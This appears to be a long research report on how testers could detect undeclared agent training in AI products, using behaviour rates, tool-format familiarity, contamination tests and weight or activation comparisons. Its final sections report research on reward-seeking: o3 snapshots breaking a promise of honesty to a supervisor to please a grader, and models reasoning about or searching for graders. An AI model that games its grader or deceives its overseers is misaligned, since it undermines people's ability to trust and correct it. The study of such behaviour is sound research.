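Dividing a behaviour's rate in the post-trained model by its rate in the base model gives a rough likelihood ratio for that behaviour in a single run. For both Qwen and MiMo, the post-trained version is about twice as likely as the base version to make a valid new edit after a failed test. Explicit submission is 2.5 times as likely after post-training for Qwen and 3.3 times as likely for MiMo.

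Testing is almost useless as positive evidence, because a run that includes it is only 1.1 or 1.3 times as probable from a post-trained model as from its base model. The absence of testing can be informative. A run without any testing is about 4 times as probable from Qwen's base model as from its post-trained version, and about 100 times as probable for MiMo. These ratios reflect all of post-training and the difference in protocol. An evaluator also can't multiply them across a hundred runs of the same product, because all the runs share one training history. It is better to compare the product's overall rate of testing with those of the reference models.

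The ranking below also takes the other studies into account.

| Behaviour, strongest evidence first | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing work after a failure | About 30 points more common after post-training; better actions after planted errors | Changes little once a model is already good at it |
| Finishing and submitting | 32 and 62 points more common after post-training | Depends on step limits, and instruction training may teach it |
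| Checking its own work | Rereading edited files rose from 74% to 98% with more reinforcement learning | Base models already test in most runs |
| Avoiding loops | Fell after fine-tuning on 491 trajectories | Still frequent in the trained models |
| Valid tool calls | 97% before the model saw any trajectories | Nearly every recent model does well |

Correctly formatted tool calls are weak evidence of agent training. Frequent format errors are slightly stronger evidence against it, provided the tester has ruled out a badly matched scaffold as the cause.

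The evidence on planning is mixed. Post-trained models changed exactly the same files as the reference repair about 15 points more often than base models, but ASAP's opening steps may already have pointed the base models to some of those files. Finishing is a more useful sign of agent training, and Cao and Liu include it in their definition of planning. MiMo's base model often kept exploring without ever making an edit, which suggests it could investigate a problem but had trouble deciding when to act.

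Of the three abilities, error recovery is the strongest evidence of agent training, especially when the product has to revise its own work after a test fails. Switching to another command after a clear error message is much weaker evidence, because chat models could already do that in early 2023.

The table omits the length of an agent's run because training can increase or decrease it. When Du and colleagues trained a model, the average rose from 47 turns to 83. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median on one set of software tasks fell from 150 steps to 98.

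### Why open base models are not a clean baseline

Qin and colleagues ran six openly available base models through ASAP. The models solved 4% to 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3.5-35B solved the most. Base models have not been post-trained, but their developers may have included agent trajectories in earlier training, so this result doesn't establish that a modern model can solve 39% of these tasks without agent training.

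At least one of the four developers behind these models added agent data during mid-training. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports using large-scale synthetic agent trajectories at that stage, though the released base model may have come from before it. Singhal and colleagues name several other recent coding models that had a similar mid-training stage.

The evidence that Qwen3.5 was trained on agent work is indirect. Its 35-billion-parameter base model solved 34% of the tasks in SWE-agent, while Qwen3-30B, a similarly sized model from the previous generation, solved 7%. Qin and colleagues then lightly fine-tuned both models on the same 70,000 examples. The older model gained 12 points and the newer one only 3, which reduced the gap from 27 points to 18. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern when newer models had already been trained for a test.

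Most of the gap remained, however, and the part that closed has other explanations. The older model may have needed the fine-tuning mainly to learn the format, and the researchers switched from ASAP to the ordinary scaffold at the same time. Qwen3.5 may also simply be a better model. A low score doesn't prove that pretraining was clean either, since the GLM-4.5 base model solved only 16% to 20%.

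The 39% is therefore best treated as what a model can do before post-training but after training on an unknown amount of agent data. If it were used as the expected score for an honest product, real agent training could go undetected. The 10.15% from the second-stage model is closer to a baseline without agent data, because its developers state that they had not yet added trajectories. But it comes from one model, which the researchers had to run beyond the context length it was trained for, so an honest product of the same size could well score higher.

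## How agent ability can arise from other kinds of training

If a tester finds a clear capability gap and the developer insists that its account of the training is true, the developer could explain the gap in several ways. It may have trained the product to make single tool calls, to repair software in a fixed sequence of steps, or to reason at length, and the product may have generalised from that training to agent work. The training data may also have included records of agents at work, even if the developer never ran an agent. Those records could have come from text collected from the web or data generated with another company's model.

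If a product's agent ability generalised from bounded tasks, the developer declared everything and the tester predicted too little ability from that training. If agent records got into the training data, the product did have agent training, and the developer and tester can only dispute whether the developer knew.

### Single tool calls and short tasks

Evidence from earlier models suggests that learning to write single correct tool calls does little to help a model complete tasks that need many calls in a row. GPT-4's time horizon hardly changed after OpenAI trained it on function calls. Qin and colleagues tested a model that had not yet been trained on any trajectories, and it solved few tasks even though nearly all its calls were valid.

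Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, tested the idea on a model whose entire training they controlled. They built three artificial worlds, about alchemy, farming and electronics, in which a player combines items by recipe to make a target item. Each world has 200 kinds of item on five levels. To make a higher-level item, the player must first make its ingredients from lower-level ones, and the starting inventory includes some items the player doesn't need. They trained a model with about 100 million weights from scratch only on solutions in these worlds, so it could not have picked up planning from the web.

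A short task takes one to five steps, a middle task six to eight, and a long task nine or more. The table gives the share of new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| All short data, 5% of the middle data | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
| All short and middle data, 5% of the long data | 91% | 47% | 11% |
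| All short and middle data, 50% of the long data | 99% | 90% | 79% |

The model trained only on short tasks could make individual items and chain up to five steps, but almost never six. Adding a small amount of longer data greatly improved its results on middle tasks. The effect on long tasks was weaker than it appears in the table, because a model trained on all the middle data and no long data already solved 2.7% of them.

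Some of the results are odd. For example, adding 5% of the long data cut average success on middle tasks from 88% to 42%. There is no obvious reason for such a large drop, so the figures may vary a good deal between training runs. The model was also tiny and wasn't trained on plans written by people, such as recipes or repair manuals. A large language model is trained on millions of such plans and may combine its skills much more easily. The study does show that skills don't combine into long plans automatically, so a developer who points only to single-call training has explained the product's neat tool calls but little of its ability to carry out long plans.

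### A repair workflow that became an agent

Fixed workflows are a better explanation. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 72 billion weights for a workflow called Agentless, in which ordinary software controls the order of the steps. Given a description of a fault and a list of the project's files, the model names the files to change. In a separate request, it receives the contents of those files and writes the repair. It also writes tests that should fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. Each request takes a single reply, so a developer could honestly say that such a product only performs bounded tasks.

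The researchers mid-trained the Qwen2.5-72B base model on about 150 billion tokens of software data, then fine-tuned it on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding a repair only if it passed the project's real tests.

When they measured the result, the model wrote 40 repairs and 40 test files for each fault. The software ran every test file against every repair and chose the repair i with the highest score:

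S_i = Σ_j FP(i, j) ÷ Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i, j) ÷ Σ_j P(j).

F(j) is the number of checks in test file j that fail on the original code, and FP(i, j) is how many of those pass after repair i. P(j) is the number that pass on the original code, and PP(i, j) is how many of those still pass after repair i. A repair therefore scores well if it removes the fault without breaking anything else. The model's repairs, chosen by this score, solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified. With one repair and one test file, the figure was 48.0%, which is fairer to compare with a single agent run.

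Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 trajectories that other researchers had collected with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let it work freely for up to 100 turns. As an agent it solved 48.6% of the tasks on a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To see how much the earlier training had helped, they did the same with the base model and with versions saved after each stage, using between 100 and 5,016 trajectories. The base model scored highest with the full set, about 1.5 × 2²⁸ tokens. The final version matched that score with 100 trajectories, or 2²³ tokens, one forty-eighth as much agent data.

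The mid-training data already included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work, so 100 trajectories, or a good scaffold in their place, may not be enough to turn an honest repair product into a decent agent. To produce the simulated work, the researchers had another model explore projects with tools for opening and searching files. They then rewrote real code changes as trajectories, using the programmers' notes as the agent's reasoning and their edits as its actions. They also made the simulated agent open irrelevant files and remark that it didn't need to change them.

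The training run repeated this data four times, so it made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens, about a hundred times the size of the 5,016 trajectories that followed. A developer that declared such a model free of agent training would be wrong, even if the developer had only wanted a better repair tool.

Another reason for doubt is that once the researchers used 200 trajectories, the version saved after mid-training performed about as well as the final one. Much of the saving may therefore have come from mid-training, which included the simulated agent work, rather than from the reasoning examples or the reinforcement learning. Measuring the contribution of the simulated runs would require a version trained on the same data without them.

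NVIDIA's mid-training experiment comes closest to that missing comparison. Besides the small gains already described, Singhal and colleagues report results after a shorter round of fine-tuning. On a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages, the model solved 48.6% of tasks without mid-training, 48.4% with mid-training on natural software data, and 56.8% when trajectories were added to that data. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the natural data seemed to lower scores slightly, although those scores are noisy. The comparison with Kimi-Dev is loose because NVIDIA didn't format its data as answers in a repair workflow. Still, the results make similar explanations for other models, based on pull requests and build logs, look weak.

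Kimi-Dev's simulated agents could not run code, because many of the projects lacked a working environment, so they could not learn to respond to failed tests. The results fit this, since the final version's advantage over the base model came mostly from repairs that were correct before the agent saw any test results. Yang and colleagues counted these repairs over three runs of the 500 tasks. Agents built on the base model were right 484 times when they first finished a repair and gained another 94 successes by the end. Agents built on the final version were right 605 times and gained another 113.

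Of the 140 extra successes, 121 came from better first repairs. When the first repair was wrong, the share of attempts that eventually succeeded rose only from about 9% to 13%. This measure is coarse because the later gains also depend on how well the agent writes its own tests. But it suggests that the earlier training made the agent much better at first repairs and only slightly better at revising them.

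### Reasoning training

A model that reasons at length plans, reconsiders and tries again within one reply. Some of this probably carries over to agent work, and the Kimi-Dev versions suggest that it does. Before any training on agent trajectories, and after a single step of it, the versions with reasoning training did better than the one with mid-training alone. After fine-tuning on the full set of trajectories, agents built on the base model stopped benefiting from extra turns at around 50. The limit was about 60 turns for the mid-trained version and 70 for the version with reasoning examples, while the final version was still improving beyond 70.

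When the researchers ran the versions directly in an agent scaffold, the final one did worse than the one before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had become too specialized to the format of the repair workflow. A tester could easily mistake this failure to transfer for a lack of ability.

In their artificial worlds, Men and colleagues compared models that only named the next action with models that first wrote out the goal, the recipe and the missing ingredients. Writing these out raised average success by 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium-length tasks and 46 on long ones. Both groups had trained on complete plans, so the result shows that reasoning helps a model use planning data, but not that it can replace such data.

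General training clearly matters to some extent for agent ability. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web research, finds that fine-tuning on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its tools. Mixing agent examples with general ones throughout fine-tuning produced better agents than training on general examples first and agent examples afterwards.

A developer could fairly cite this kind of result, but it explains little of a capability gap. Reasoning training also raises scores in mathematics and programming, and the tester has already used those scores to predict the product's agent ability. Reasoning training can explain a gap only to the extent that it helps agent work more than it helps the ordinary benchmarks.

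### Agent logs in web data

A developer may also have unknowingly collected agent runs from the web, and agents probably wrote some of the pull requests in a recent collection. It is not known how much this adds to a model's ability.

The 5% in the planning study was a share of data made up entirely of plans, so it doesn't show that a similarly small amount of agent data would be enough in a general crawl. If a developer's crawl included a billion tokens of agent logs among 15 trillion tokens of text, the logs would make up less than 0.01% of it. A model could learn from them what an agent log looks like, but it seems unlikely to learn much about finishing a long task.

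The quality of the logs is also a problem. When Men and colleagues mixed good and poor ways of solving the tasks, with two poor ones for every good one, average success on middle and long tasks fell to almost nothing. An early AutoGPT log, full of repeated commands, may be worse than no log. NVIDIA filtered its trajectories to remove unfinished runs, malformed calls and runs in which the agent kept reopening the same files, which a developer who didn't know it had any logs would not have done.

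One result makes the web explanation more plausible. The model trained mostly on poor solutions had also seen good ones, including long plans, and later training could bring them out. Reinforcement learning on short tasks alone raised its success rate on middle tasks from nearly zero to 5%. Training it on short tasks to match an expert teacher's choices raised the rate to 23%. Web logs and honest training on bounded tasks might therefore together produce an ability that neither would produce alone. No one has shown this in a full-sized model, and checking it for a particular product would require searching the developer's data.

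### How few trajectories are enough

A hidden training programme might not need much data. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 78 recorded sessions raised its average score on AgencyBench, a test of long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%. To produce the 78 sessions, four doctoral students worked through software and research tasks with GPT-5 as the agent, continuing until each task succeeded. The sessions averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total.

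GLM-4.5 was already an agent before LIMI trained it on 78 examples, so the result doesn't show that 78 examples can turn a chatbot into an agent. *GLM-4.5* describes how the model's developers trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent work and conversation, then used millions of examples to teach a single model to imitate all three. That model solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified before LIMI.

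The test also suited the training unusually well. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and the researchers used the same command-line program to collect the training sessions and run the test. One task is to build a Gomoku game in stages, and the paper uses a staged Gomoku build as an example of its user queries. If that query was in the training set, the model had practised at least one of the test tasks.

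Scores on other tests rose far less. The paper reports that the average rose from 43.0% to 57.2% when the models could use the command-line program, but states that this average includes AgencyBench. On the seven other tests, the average rose from 42.1% to 45.6% after fine-tuning. Without the program, the reported average rose from 48.7% to 50.0%. The 78 examples mostly fitted a trained agent to a particular kind of work.

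*daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes a similar experiment without a stronger teacher. The researchers linked up to five related pull requests into one long job, so that the model had to build on its own earlier changes. GLM-4.6, the successor to GLM-4.5, attempted these jobs and graded the results against the programmers' real changes. The researchers kept 239 runs, averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls each, and fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on them.

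GLM-4.6 was a capable agent before this training. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.8% to 63.2%, a difference of 12 tasks that could partly be luck. On Toolathlon it rose from 15.7% to 23.1%, which is eight more tasks out of 108. Three weaker Qwen3 models fine-tuned on the same runs each gained between one and two points on SWE-bench Verified.

Two results are better guides to how much agent data a model with less preparation needs. Pan and colleagues nearly tripled a coding model's success rate with 491 trajectories, and Kimi-Dev needed 100 to match the base model's best score. Both sets contain fewer than ten million tokens, which a few people could collect in secret. A programme of that size would probably not produce a leading agent, though, because developers of leading agents report agent training on a far larger scale.

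More training data can also make a model worse. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 66,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its success on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 40.4%. Fine-tuning on the researchers' own trajectories from 2,786 single pull requests cut it to 16.6%. A developer could run a hidden training programme, get results like these and sell a product with no capability gap.

### Distillation from another company's agent

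Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may pass on agent abilities without the developer intending it. For example, the developer of a question-answering product might buy explanations and short programs written by a leading model. If the data contains only single replies, it includes no agent trajectories, but the replies may still reflect habits that the leading model learned as an agent, such as checking its work. A supplier might also include some agent runs without the buyer noticing.

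A developer could just as easily use distillation to get around a rule. It could train an agent privately, or pay another company to do it, and then train the product on the agent's transcripts. It could declare the last step as fine-tuning on synthetic data, which would be true but badly misleading. GLM-4.5's developers openly describe a similar process, in which the final model learns from a separate agent expert. A declaration that covered only the final model would leave out the expert's reinforcement learning.

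Training a model on another model's agent trajectories is agent training, no matter who ran the agent. Training on single replies from that other model is harder to classify, and anyone writing a rule against agent training would have to decide whether to cover it.

Distillation is a less reliable explanation for a large gap than it may seem, because training on a strong agent's output can help only a little or even do harm. The 66,000 trajectories that harmed GLM-4.6 came from a strong agent. Men and colleagues trained a student model to match a teacher that solved every task but used different recipes from the student's for the same goals. The student's average success rose from 26% to 32%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 44% to 37%. When the teacher used the student's own recipes, average success reached 41%.

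Models may learn to recover from mistakes especially poorly from polished examples. Men and colleagues found very few successful runs in which the model had taken a wrong step, and argue that training on perfect solutions is not enough to teach recovery. The LIMI sessions, by contrast, include the failures and repairs that came before each success. If a developer says that it distilled only finished answers, it is still surprising if the product reliably undoes its own bad edits.

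### Which gaps generalisation can explain

Kimi-Dev suggests a practical way to test a developer's explanation that agent ability came from other training. The model solved 48.0% of the tasks in a fixed workflow with one repair and one test, and 48.6% as an agent. The scores are close partly by coincidence, since the agent had further training, but they show that a good score on an agent benchmark can come mostly from skill at repairing code. A tester should therefore run the suspect product both ways. If it does about as well in a workflow where every step is fixed in advance, training on bounded repairs could explain most of the gap.

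A product that does much better when it works freely is harder to explain. A fault in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows what working freely adds. In the workflow, Kimi-Dev never picked the right file in 40 attempts. As an agent, it made a plausible repair, then ran a short script that showed the fault was still there. It wrote another script to inspect the related parts of the program one by one, which led it to the right file. Agents built on the three earlier versions also detected that their repairs had failed, but never found the right file.

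Generalisation from other kinds of training is a good explanation for valid tool calls, for finding the right part of a program and for getting a repair right the first time, but a poor one for completing long chains of dependent steps or turning many failed first attempts into successes. It is uncertain how poor, because the best-controlled evidence comes from a toy model and Kimi-Dev's training included some agent data. Before treating a product with these last two abilities as suspicious, the tester should add reference models with the same kinds of declared training as the product, such as single-reply repair or long reasoning. Otherwise the tester will underestimate how often honest products show the same behaviour.

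Even if only agent data could explain a gap, the gap would not show why the data was in the training set. A trajectory changes a model's weights in the same way whether an engineer chose it, a supplier included it or a crawler collected it. Kimi-Dev's simulated runs teach both agent skills and code repair, so they could be useful to a developer that wanted an agent or to one that wanted only a better repair tool. To tell these developers apart, an investigator would need evidence from the company, such as purchase records or the instructions engineers gave when they assembled the data.

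## Traces of agent training other than ability

A model trained on agent trajectories may learn the tool names, tags, standard instructions and particular tasks they contain, along with the ability to act. A model that only generalised from bounded tasks would not have learned these details, so they can help a tester decide whether agent training or generalisation explains a capability gap. A tester with more access can look for more of them.

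### Familiarity with one tool format

Every scaffold has its own command format. One might put a file edit between two tags, while another requires JSON with particular field names. A model trained on thousands of sessions in one format should handle it better than an unfamiliar format that does the same job.

To test this through an API, the tester invents a format with the same commands and equally plain names, then runs the suspect product and the reference models on the same tasks in both. Let K be the success rate in the known format and I the rate in the invented one. Then

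familiarity = (K_suspect − I_suspect) − (K_reference − I_reference).

Subtracting the product's score in the other format from its score in the known format removes its general ability, and subtracting the same gap for the reference models removes any difference in difficulty between the formats. If a suspect product scores 52% in the known format and 38% in the other, and the reference models average 31% and 28% (invented numbers), the gaps are 14 and 3 points, so the product has an unexplained advantage of 11 points in the known format. The reference models are needed because the score of a product with no hidden training can also depend heavily on the format, as that of Qwen3.5-35B's base model did.

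In a stricter version, the tester leaves out the documentation, describes the tools in ordinary words without giving the field names, and checks whether the product still writes the correct names. This works only if they are hard to guess.

Training can make a model depend heavily on a particular format. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a chat format called Harmony, and users have found that small departures from it sometimes make the models produce gibberish. OpenAI disclosed this training in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers Harmony in a section on post-training for reasoning and tool use.

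A model can reproduce a scaffold's format without agent training, mainly because many scaffolds are open source and a web crawl will include their code, manuals and logs. A private format is much better evidence, but outsiders can test only the formats they know. If a model reproduces the format of another company's commercial agent, the developer may just have distilled from that agent. A developer could also easily remove this trace by rewriting its trajectories in the product's own format before training. Training in many formats, as NVIDIA did, would probably have a similar effect, and developers have other reasons to do that.

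### Absent tools, graders and recited tasks

A product without tools may still refer to them. It might report that it has run the tests, which is weak evidence of agent training because programmers often write such sentences. A complete call to a tool not mentioned in the prompt is stronger evidence. Training on single tool calls could explain one such call, but not a product that then invents a result, reacts to it and makes another call.

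Some models also refer to a grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. Schoen, who studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reports that models in agentic coding environments reason about a literal "grader" and search for one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from several developers. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about graders in about 30% of transcripts.

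Most of these examples come from unfinished models whose full reasoning the researchers could read. Someone using an app may see only a summary of the reasoning or none at all, so a developer can hide this trace without retraining the model. Models can also think about graders without writing it down. Anthropic monitored Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

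Another approach is to give the model almost no prompt and see what it writes. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, did this with several model families. More than half of what gpt-oss produced was mathematics and programming, and Qwen models wrote a large number of multiple-choice exam questions. The pattern held when the company changed the prompts and the method of sorting the outputs. Some outputs degenerated into text that often resembled fragments of training data, and the researchers don't know why.

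OpenAI states that gpt-oss's pretraining data focused on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and it also declared training in reasoning. The result fits this, so a high share of programming is not evidence of agent training. Outputs would be better evidence if they opened with a task, alternated between commands and their results, and ended with a submission. The tester would have to compare how often such outputs appear in the tested model and in reference models of the same date, because later web crawls contain more agent logs. The test also needs an API that accepts raw text, since an app adds its own hidden instructions to an empty prompt.

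The tester can also check whether a model was trained on a particular task by giving it the first half of the task's description and seeing whether it continues word for word. Many software tasks come from public bug reports, which any model may have read, so the instructions that the environment's designers added to the report are better evidence. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own replies and doesn't train it to reproduce the task, so a model could practise a task thousands of times and still be unable to recite it. An output filter that blocks long matches with the training data would also hide any recitation.

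### Testing whether a text was in the training data

If the API returns token probabilities, the tester can look for traces that the model would never write out. The oldest tests use perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both raise the probability a model assigns to its training texts. A tester could compare how well the product predicts a published collection of trajectories and new trajectories by the same agent on newer tasks. If it predicts the old ones much better, it has probably trained on them or on something very similar, though perhaps only through a web crawl.

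Reinforcement learning largely escapes such tests because it raises the reward of the model's own replies, not the probability of a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for a different effect. When a model has been rewarded many times on one problem, it tends to settle into a narrow way of solving it. Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model for a solution, shows it that solution and asks for a different one. For each token of both replies, it computes the entropy, which is high when the model is unsure what to write next:

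H_t = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v),

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. This gives two sequences of entropies, E₁ and E₂. The score is

score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (shorter length ÷ longer length),

where the cosine is close to 1 when the two sequences rise and fall together, and the software pads the shorter sequence with zeros. A high score means that the model stayed on the same path when asked to leave it, which suggests that it practised the problem in training.

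To test the method, Tao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning themselves. For two of the four sets of problems, they put half the questions from a mathematics competition into a larger training set and left out the other half. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training problem scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Average AUC, Qwen2.5-7B | Average AUC, DeepSeek-Math-7B |
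|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% (looks only at the least probable tokens) | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recall (adds unrelated text before the problem) | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique is clearly the best of these, but its AUC of 0.70 is low for a method used to make accusations. Tao and colleagues don't give a detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the scores for training problems and unused problems followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unused problems would catch only about 18% of training problems. A problem would then be less than four times as likely to be flagged if the model had trained on it than if it hadn't. The estimates are also rough because each competition supplied only 15 problems of each kind, which gives an AUC of 0.72 a standard error of about 0.09.

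The method needs little access to the model. Its AUC on one competition fell from 0.72 to 0.70 when it used only the three most probable tokens at each step, which some APIs return. It also worked better on problems that were less likely to be in the model's pretraining data, so recent problems are better for testing.

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) uses the model's internal activations instead, which requires access to the weights. It blanks out the key information in a problem and measures how far the model's internal state moves, compared with the same change to similar problems. It also measures how much the state varies when the blanked problem is reworded. Problems from the training data tend to produce a larger shift when blanked and less variation when reworded. On one model, the combined score reached an AUC of 0.80 and caught 46% of training problems at a false-alarm rate of 5%,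 so a training problem was about nine times as likely to be flagged as one the model hadn't trained on.

The test behind that figure used 30 training problems and 30 unused ones, so 5% amounts to one or two false alarms. The unused problems all came from a 2026 competition, while the training problems came from older collections. The score may therefore partly reflect a difference in style, or the models' exposure to the older problems in pretraining.

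A tester is more likely to detect hidden training by testing a whole collection of tasks at once. With 200 tasks that the developer may have used and 200 equivalent new ones, an AUC of 0.64 would be nearly five standard errors from chance. But pooling would make any other systematic difference between the two sets look just as convincing, so the new tasks have to match the old ones closely in source, length and difficulty.

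Both studies used mathematics or logic problems that a model answers in one reply. It is unclear how well the methods would work on agent runs, where tool output can make two attempts differ even if the model has memorised its approach. A positive result would also show only that the model had practised a task, not that it had trained as an agent. Kimi-Dev practised repairing real software faults by reinforcement learning in single replies, and the test would flag an honest developer of a similar product if it used the same faults. The tester also has to guess which tasks the developer used, so a developer that writes its own tasks and keeps them private doesn't need to remove any traces.

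### Special tokens and the declared base model

Published weights come with a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Some of these are special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, such as the start of a tool call. OpenAI states that the gpt-oss tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o with tokens made for its Harmony chat format. Most releases also include a chat template, a short program that arranges messages, tool descriptions and tool results into the model's input format.

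A template with places for many rounds of tool calls and results seems inconsistent with a claim that the product only answers questions. But a developer that builds on another company's model usually inherits both files, and a template for looking up exchange rates may look the same as one for an agent. A developer can also delete or rename the entries in minutes.

Hiding whether training ever used a token takes a little more work. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the lists for tokens that never appeared in training tend to look alike because the model never learned to tell them apart. If the token for a tool result has a distinctive list, the model has probably seen it in use. The developer could overwrite those numbers before release, but someone might then ask why only the tool tokens look unused.

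If the developer has also published the base model, the tester can subtract one set of weights from the other. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the changes made by reinforcement learning have an unusually simple structure. For a table of weights W, a single pattern dominates the change:

W_after − W_before ≈ s · u · vᵀ,

where u and v are lists of numbers and s is the size of the change. This pattern grows roughly in a straight line as training continues. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation of the same models produced neither effect.

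Checking for the straight line requires snapshots from during training, so a tester with only the released product and its base can't do it. The simple pattern may also be hard to find among the changes from fine-tuning. Finding it in a product whose developer declared no reinforcement learning would cast serious doubt on the declaration, but wouldn't show whether the model had practised on agent tasks or on something else, such as algebra. A developer can also prevent the comparison by keeping the base model private, or make it useless by publishing a "base" that was already trained on the agent data.

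### What narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it reads, and comparing them can reveal what a model trained on last. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, had a fine-tuned model and its original read the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens j, they took the difference between the activations in the middle layer,

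δ_j = h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original),

and averaged it over all the passages. They then translated the average into the words it most resembled, and also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. A model that researchers had fine-tuned on false facts about baking began to answer a request for a joke with cake recipes.

The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. When it could only chat with the models, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the base model instead of the chat version, so ordinary post-training did not hide them.

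A small secret programme might leave a trace like this. The 491 trajectories that Pan and colleagues used were all on software repair, about as narrow a subject as the data Minder and colleagues studied. If a developer trained on a similar set as a last step, the difference might translate into words about commands and tests. None of the 33 cases included trajectories, so this is a guess. Declared training on bounded code repair could also produce many of the same words, because the method recovers the subject of the data, not whether the model acted.

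The method is much less promising for a large training programme. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat model. Adding one passage of unrelated text for every ten training examples substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. Developers mix their data like this for ordinary reasons. In the last part of Nanbeige4.2-3B's fine-tuning, for example, other data was nearly half the volume of the agent data. A developer that wanted to hide its training would have to do very little, although in one of the three models tested, mixing also made the new material harder to learn.

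### Reward-seeking

After a lot of reinforcement learning, a model may come to aim at whatever the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to see in normal use because graders usually reward what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave the same way.

To separate them, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers a behaviour and another authority, such as the company's leadership, opposes it. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of the behaviour in the two copies, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

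Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂).

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right one each time.

They then applied it to snapshots of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%. Δ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 as reinforcement learning went on.

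This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but nothing in the mechanism requires an agent. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in the average of z = Cov(w ÷ w̄, z),

where z measures a trait, w is reproductive success and w̄ is its average. In training, the model's replies take the place of organisms and reward determines which kinds become more common. If replies that consider the grader tend to earn more, that habit spreads even though nobody set out to reward it. This can happen with mathematics problems as easily as with software projects, because both have graders. A developer that declared reinforcement learning for reasoning has therefore already given an innocent explanation.

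Strong reward-seeking is perhaps a little more likely after agent training, because agent training often uses many different environments. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses. But a developer could get the same variety from puzzles, mathematics and single-reply programming.

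The absence of reward-seeking doesn't help a developer either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always leave a reward-seeking trace that this method can detect.

Comparing a product's behavior across settings might give more specific evidence of agent training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments but not in ordinary chat. If a suspect product sided with the grader far more in long tool-using tasks than in single-reply programming, and the reference models didn't, training on reasoning would be a poor explanation for the difference.

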